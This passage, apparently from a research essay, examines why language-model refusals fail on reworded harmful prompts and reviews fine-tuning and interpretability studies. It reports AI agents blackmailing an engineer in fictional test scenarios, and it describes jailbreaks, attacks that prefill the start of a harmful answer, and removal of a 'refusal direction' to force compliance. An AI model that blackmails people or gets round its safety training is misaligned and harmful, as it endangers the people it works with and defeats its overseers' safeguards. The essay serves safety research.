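The choice of measure matters even more, because average harmfulness can fall while the paraphrase gap widens. Suppose a model at first refuses 60% of its training prompts and 55% of rewordings, and later refuses 98% and 71%. It is safer on both, but the gap has grown from 5 percentage points to 27. López-Ávila and colleagues compared refusal rates on two sets of new political prompts, but they warn against treating this as a paraphrase test because the sets came from different versions of their prompt generator.

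### An experiment that would decide the matter

Experimenters could settle most of this by fine-tuning one model many times while varying the LoRA rank, the number of passes over the data and the share of wrong labels. They would need a pretrained model that rarely refuses, so that any refusals came from the fine-tuning.

A suitable training set might contain 2,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 2,000 similar-sounding harmless prompts with helpful answers. The experimenters would hold back another 2,000 of each. They would reword every harmful prompt in both sets several times, sometimes making small word changes and sometimes changing the form or framing, and have people confirm that the meaning was the same.

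The three settings could work as follows:

- **Rank.** *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that raising the rank increases how much an adapter can memorise before it saturates, so rank is a reasonable way to vary capacity. The experimenters would first run a coarse sweep to find where the model fits its training set, then add more ranks around that point. Following Ma, they would continue past full rank and also train the same layers directly.
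- **Passes.** They could test anything from 1 to 300 passes. To avoid comparing finished runs with half-finished ones, they could copy Tan and colleagues, who branched off from one long run at several points and lowered the learning rate to zero on each branch.
- **Wrong labels.** They would swap 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels, so that some harmful prompts got helpful answers and some harmless prompts got refusals.

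A fourth comparison would test the main rival explanation, that the training prompts are too alike. The experimenters could train one model on 2,000 harmful requests worded in the same style and another on 400 harmful requests, each worded in five styles, so that both models train on 2,000 prompts. They would then test both on styles that neither had seen.

The table shows what three explanations predict for the paraphrase gap.

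| Change | The threshold causes the gap | Narrow prompts cause the gap | Ordinary overfitting causes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rank | Peaks near the measured threshold, then shrinks | Stays wide at every rank that learns to refuse | Widens and doesn't shrink again |
| More passes | The peak moves to a lower rank | Little change once refusals are learned | Widens |
| More wrong labels | The peak gets taller | Little change | Widens most at high ranks |
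| More varied wording | A peak remains at the threshold | Shrinks at every rank | Shrinks somewhat |
| New seed | Failures differ most at the peak | Mostly the same rewordings fail | Failures differ more as the fit gets closer |

The real result could be a mixture of these cases. On the weak reading of the proposed link, for example, the threshold would add a bump of a few points to a much larger gap, most of which varied wording could remove. On the strong reading, most of the gap would appear near the threshold and disappear beyond it.

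Detecting a small bump would take many seeds. If the gap typically varies by 3 points from seed to seed, 20 runs at each setting would give a standard error of about 1 point for the difference between two settings. That would be enough to see a bump of 3 points, which would be hidden by the variation between seeds if there were only two or three. Ten ranks, four noise levels and 20 seeds make 800 runs, so the experimenters would probably run the full grid on a model with about 1 billion parameters and repeat the most informative settings on a larger one.

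Researchers should record when the model first declines every training prompt and when it first reproduces every refusal word for word. If the gap peaks at one of these points and not the other, that would show which kind of memorisation matters. They should also count how often a model that declines a prompt declines its rewordings.

Finally, the experimenters should repeat some runs the way developers train, with a few passes, clean labels and a checkpoint chosen on held-out prompts. If a peak appears after 100 passes with 20% of labels wrong but not in these ordinary runs, the theory would hold for refusals but wouldn't help developers predict when their own models will fail.

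## What explains brittle refusals better than the threshold?

The content of the training data explains brittle refusals better than the threshold does. If every harmful training prompt combines a harmful meaning with alarming wording, a model can fit the data perfectly by relying mostly on the wording. It will then miss harmful requests in calmer words, however far it is from the interpolation threshold. Researchers have greatly changed model behaviour by changing the training answers while keeping the amount of data about the same, but most of them measured false refusals or other kinds of misconduct rather than the paraphrase gap.

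### A brittle refusal with no noise

Suppose a model represents each prompt with two numbers, one for how harmful its meaning is and one for how alarming its wording is. The harmful training prompts are all (1, 2), with a target of 1 for "refuse". The harmless ones are all (0, 0), with a target of 0. The model scores each prompt with a weighted sum of the two numbers and refuses if the score is above 0.5.

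Any weights (a, b) with a + 2b = 1 fit these data exactly. Minimum-norm least squares gives the smallest such weights, (0.2, 0.4). A paraphrase that keeps the harmful meaning but uses calm words is (1, 0), so it scores 0.2 and the model answers it. The same weights also make the model refuse a harmless question with alarming wording, such as how to "kill" a computer process, which is (0, 2) and scores 0.8.

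Every label in this example is correct, so label noise can't cause the paraphrase gap. Adding copies of the same prompts doesn't change the weights. Extra capacity doesn't necessarily help either, because the paraphrase would still score 0.2 if the model had ten copies of each feature. The gap therefore has no peak in this example and doesn't shrink as the model grows.

One new example is enough to fix the failure on reworded prompts. If the developer adds the paraphrase (1, 0) with a target of 1, the only weights that fit exactly are (1, 0), which put all the weight on meaning. Adding the harmless prompt (0, 2) with a target of 0 gives the same weights. Either way, the model now has two weights constrained by two different examples, so it is exactly at the interpolation threshold. Under the hypothesis, refusals should be most brittle there, but this model makes no mistakes because there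 is no noise to amplify.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense experiment is a real counterpart to the two-feature example, except that their reworded examples also increased false refusals.

Wording matters less when the model represents meaning more strongly. If the harmful training prompts were (1, 0.5), the weights would be (0.8, 0.4) and the calm paraphrase would score 0.8. A pretrained model that represents meaning strongly may therefore need few paraphrases in its training data. The "refusal triggers" of Xue and colleagues are plausible real examples of the wording feature. This feature plays the same role as the backgrounds in the bird photos of Sagawa and colleagues.

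### The same prompts with different answers

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the training prompts fixed and changed only the answers. They combined 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset with 1,024 ordinary examples, and fine-tuned four models for ten passes using a version of LoRA. Most refusals in that dataset are a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that", followed by a reason. Kim and Kim had a language model move, remove or rewrite these parts.

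The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then complied with harmless prompts from XSTest and with two sets of direct harmful requests. A good model would score high in the first column and low in the other two.

| Training answers to harmful prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts | Harmful prompts, AdvBench | Harmful prompts, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
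| Reason, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% | 4% | 5% |
| One of 15 refusals, then reason | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 2% | 4% |

Removing the stock refusal raised compliance with harmless prompts from 39% to 71%, while compliance with harmful ones changed little. When GPT-5.1 replaced the original judge model, compliance with and without the stock refusal differed by at most 3 percentage points on either harmful set.

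Length doesn't explain the difference. Reasons cut to one sentence were about as long as the stock refusals, at 98 characters compared with 89, but training on them gave 74% compliance with the harmless prompts.

The most surprising result is that putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason brought back most of the false refusals, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. A fixed opening probably lets the model choose between a safety answer and an ordinary one at the first word, and any cue that separates the two kinds of training prompt is enough for that choice. Without a fixed opening, the model has to predict a reason that fits the request, so it gets more practice using the request's meaning.

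Kim and Kim found more direct evidence of reliance on cues. They blanked out parts of each prompt, one at a time, and measured how much the model's uncertainty about its first token changed. When they inspected the parts that changed it most, they found risky-sounding words in 48 of 79 harmless XSTest prompts for the model trained on stock refusals and reasons, and no such cases for the model trained on reasons alone.

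In another test, they added stock refusals only to the roughly 51 answers whose prompts contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless prompts containing it fell from 88% to 72%, but stayed between 88% and 90% in the models with stock refusals attached to other words. The result for "money" was less clear, because compliance fell from 60% to 36% but also fell to 42% in each of the models with stock refusals attached to other words.

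Removing stock refusals still helped with more data and larger models. When Kim and Kim raised the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048, compliance with harmless prompts fell from 48% to 16% in the Llama model trained on stock refusals alone, but stayed at about 70% in the one trained on reasons alone. In Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters, dropping the stock refusal and keeping the reason raised compliance by 25, 28 and 37 percentage points.

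These results concern false refusals, whereas the paraphrase gap concerns harmful requests that a model stops refusing once they are reworded. The closest evidence on that gap comes from four tests of harmful requests, many of them disguised or adversarially worded. The four main models complied with an average of about 20% of requests after training on stock refusals alone, and about 16% after training on reasons, with or without a stock refusal. Most of that improvement came from Mistral-7B. Training on reasons may make refusals slightly more robust to unusual wording, but it has a much larger effect on false refusals.

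### Training on reasons for behaving well

Anthropic saw a larger benefit from reasons in a different kind of test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can advance its goals by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of a model behaving well in similar scenarios. Misconduct fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and deleted those instructions before training. The new answers contained more explicit ethical reasoning, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%. They got similar results when they repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts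 in every dataset, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

The training prompts did not need to resemble the test. In a separate dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the model gave thoughtful answers without having to act. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, with misconduct at about 1% in both cases.

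The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how the company wants Claude to behave. When the researchers skipped this step, misconduct rose to 19%.

This experiment concerns agents' actions, not refusals, so it's only an analogy for the paraphrase gap. The better answers also differed in several ways, and Kutasov and colleagues don't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of generally wiser advice. But the first result looks a lot like a brittle refusal, because the model often failed in new scenarios with a similar structure even though its training data consistently showed good behaviour.

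Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had a similar weakness. Anthropic trained it on the test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

Varying the context around a prompt also helped. The researchers added more varied system prompts and descriptions of unneeded tools to harmful requests from their reinforcement learning data, without changing the requests themselves. Behaviour in the agent tests then improved somewhat faster during training. Too little variety in the original data would explain this better than close fitting to the training set alone.

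### Repetitive and templated answers

Liu and colleagues also blame the form of safety answers. They argue that false refusals come from pairing varied prompts with near-identical answers, not from too little data. The very low variety described in the introduction comes from the most repetitive of the three safety datasets they examined. In the other two, about 10% and 15% of two-word sequences in the answers were distinct, still below the 20% in general instruction data.

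Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than Kim and Kim's because they removed ordinary examples as they raised the share of safety data, and either change could increase refusals. Repetitive refusals also can't explain why the model trained with no safety data in the mix already refused most of the harmless XSTest prompts.

Liu and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that affects how a model's internal activity varies. This cut false refusals on XSTest by 35 percentage points without lowering scores on the safety tests. Their explanation is hard to assess, because they say the term penalises concentrating the variation in a few directions, but their formula rewards it.

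Templated answers may also make refusals easier to undo. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on four safety datasets that ranged from a fixed refusal template to answers in many styles. The models trained on more varied answers reached higher rates of safe responses. The researchers then trained all of them further on either unsafe answers or ordinary harmless data. Among models that were equally safe at the time, those trained on narrower answers lost their safety faster.

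Their theory describes a "rebound force" that pulls a fine-tuned model back towards its earlier behaviour. In the simplest case, for a given position in the answer, it is

−A × Σpᵢ² + (1 − A) × Σqᵢ²

where A is the probability that the model gives a safe answer, pᵢ is the probability of token i given that the answer is safe, and qᵢ is the same for unsafe answers. A negative value pulls the model away from safe answers. Suppose A is 0.9 and unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten possible first tokens. If safe answers always start with the same token, the force is −0.89. If they too are spread evenly over ten tokens, it is only −0.08.

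The researchers couldn't measure this force in a full-sized language model, so they treat their results as consistent with the theory, not as a direct test of it. Losing safety during further training is also a different weakness from losing it when a user rewords a prompt. Still, the template-trained models were already less safe before any further training. Together with Kim and Kim's results, this suggests that templated refusals can make models refuse too many harmless prompts and too few harmful ones. The two-feature model also makes both mistakes, because it relies on wording.

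### What safety training changes inside a model

Several 2024 studies examined the internals of safety-trained models to find out why refusals are fragile. Later work has complicated the studies' conclusions, but none of the explanations depends on the threshold.

**Safety fine-tuning can make small changes that miss unfamiliar prompts.** In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built an artificial language in which each prompt combines a task with something to perform it on. For example, "design" might be safe with "cycle" but unsafe with "bomb". They trained small transformers to give one fixed response to every unsafe prompt. Safety fine-tuning made small changes to the weights, which strongly affected the models' internal activity on unsafe prompts but barely affected it on safe ones.

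The researchers also tested something close to a paraphrase by replacing task words in the safety data with words that had exactly the same function but never appeared in that data. When these substitutions got past the safety training, the model's internal activity looked like that of a safe prompt, so the weight changes from that training had little effect. This fits the idea that the model learned too narrow a rule.

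Jain and colleagues' results don't support the idea of a contorted fit so well. After safety fine-tuning, their model's output became less sensitive to small changes in unsafe prompts. Moving the weights further in the direction of fine-tuning also made the model trained with the weakest method more robust to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. They found similar patterns of internal activity in Llama models. However, they didn't vary model capacity to look for a peak, so sensitivity might still be higher near the threshold than elsewhere.

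According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Refusals would then be brittle because a rewording that makes the model start with "Sure" instead of "Sorry" could be enough to get a harmful answer, even if it only slightly changed the model's internal judgement of the prompt.

Developers can extend the effect of safety training further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that models trained on examples presented in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens nearly three times as strongly as models given standard preference training. The models trained in stages were also better at resisting attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer.

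*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal activity still reflects harmfulness far into an answer. Researchers can detect this signal much more clearly by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn than by looking at the text the model is writing. So a model can produce a harmful answer while some of its internal activity still indicates that the answer is harmful.

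*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traced chat models' refusals to one direction in each model's internal activity. Removing that direction made the models comply with harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A shared direction is easier to explain if the model learned a general way of refusing than if it stored a separate refusal for each training prompt. But memorised prompts could also activate a shared direction, so the finding doesn't rule out memorisation.

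The single-direction account was an oversimplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 sets of prompts, including unsafe, incomplete and impossible requests. Many of the directions were quite different, yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. Removing the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, but models still refused about 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests.

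Models also seem to represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues in which models could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal. This complicates the conclusion of Jain and colleagues that models represent successful attacks as safe. It also suggests that a model could fail to refuse a paraphrase it represents as harmful, because that representation doesn't reliably trigger a refusal. In the two-feature example, the model likewise detects the paraphrase's harmful meaning but gives it a weight of only 0.2. However, this evidence comes from jailbreaks, and refusals may fail on ordinary paraphrases for other reasons.

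### Could the threshold still matter?

The best argument for the threshold is that content and memorisation aren't separate explanations, because changing the training answers changes how much a model has to memorise. Reproducing hundreds of different reasons takes more capacity than reproducing a stock refusal, which takes almost none. Training on reasons might therefore help partly by keeping the model further from an exact fit.

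Capacity alone probably can't support this reply. By the estimates in the previous section, Kim and Kim's 256 reasons contain roughly 46,000 bits, while their rank-64 adapter could hold about 320 million bits.

Training time is a better basis for the reply. After ten passes through the training data, a model may have fitted the stock refusals almost exactly but not the reasons. On harmful test prompts, the Llama model trained with stock refusals was almost certain of its first token, while the model trained on reasons alone was about as uncertain as if choosing among three equally likely tokens. We would expect this difference if the stock refusals were easier to fit, though it doesn't measure how well either model fitted its training data.

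But two of Kim and Kim's comparisons barely change how much there is to memorise. Moving the stock refusal from the start of the answer to the end raised compliance with harmless prompts from 39% to 60%, even though the answers contained nearly the same words. Adding "Thank you for asking!" lowered compliance from 71% to 44%, although one repeated phrase contains very little information. The threshold doesn't obviously explain either result. Both concern false refusals, so they don't show whether closeness to the threshold affects lost refusals.

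The two-feature example shows how the explanations could work together. Suppose the developer adds a harmful prompt with only slightly calmer wording, (1, 1.9), instead of the much calmer (1, 0). With a correct target of 1, the exact fit still puts all the weight on meaning. But gradient descent would take a very long time to find that fit, because it learns the difference between the two prompts about 9,000 times more slowly than what they have in common. A developer who stopped early would get weights of about (0.21, 0.41), and the model would still answer the calm paraphrase, (1, 0).

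Now suppose the new target is slightly wrong, at 0.9 instead of 1. The table shows the exact fit for each choice of new prompt.

| New training prompt | Target | Exact fit | Score of the calm paraphrase (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.9), slightly calmer | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1.9), slightly calmer | 0.9 | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| (1, 0), much calmer | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0), much calmer | 0.9 | (0.9, 0.05) | 0.9 |

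All four models are at the threshold, but only one fails. That model has a noisy target and nearly identical training prompts, and fitting them exactly turns an error of 0.1 into an error of 2 on the paraphrase. With more varied prompts, the same noise does little harm.

If refusals work like this, narrow data could do more damage when a model is close to the threshold, as the weak reading of the hypothesis allows. Adding varied wording to the data would help whether or not this happens, and a developer could do it without knowing where the threshold is.
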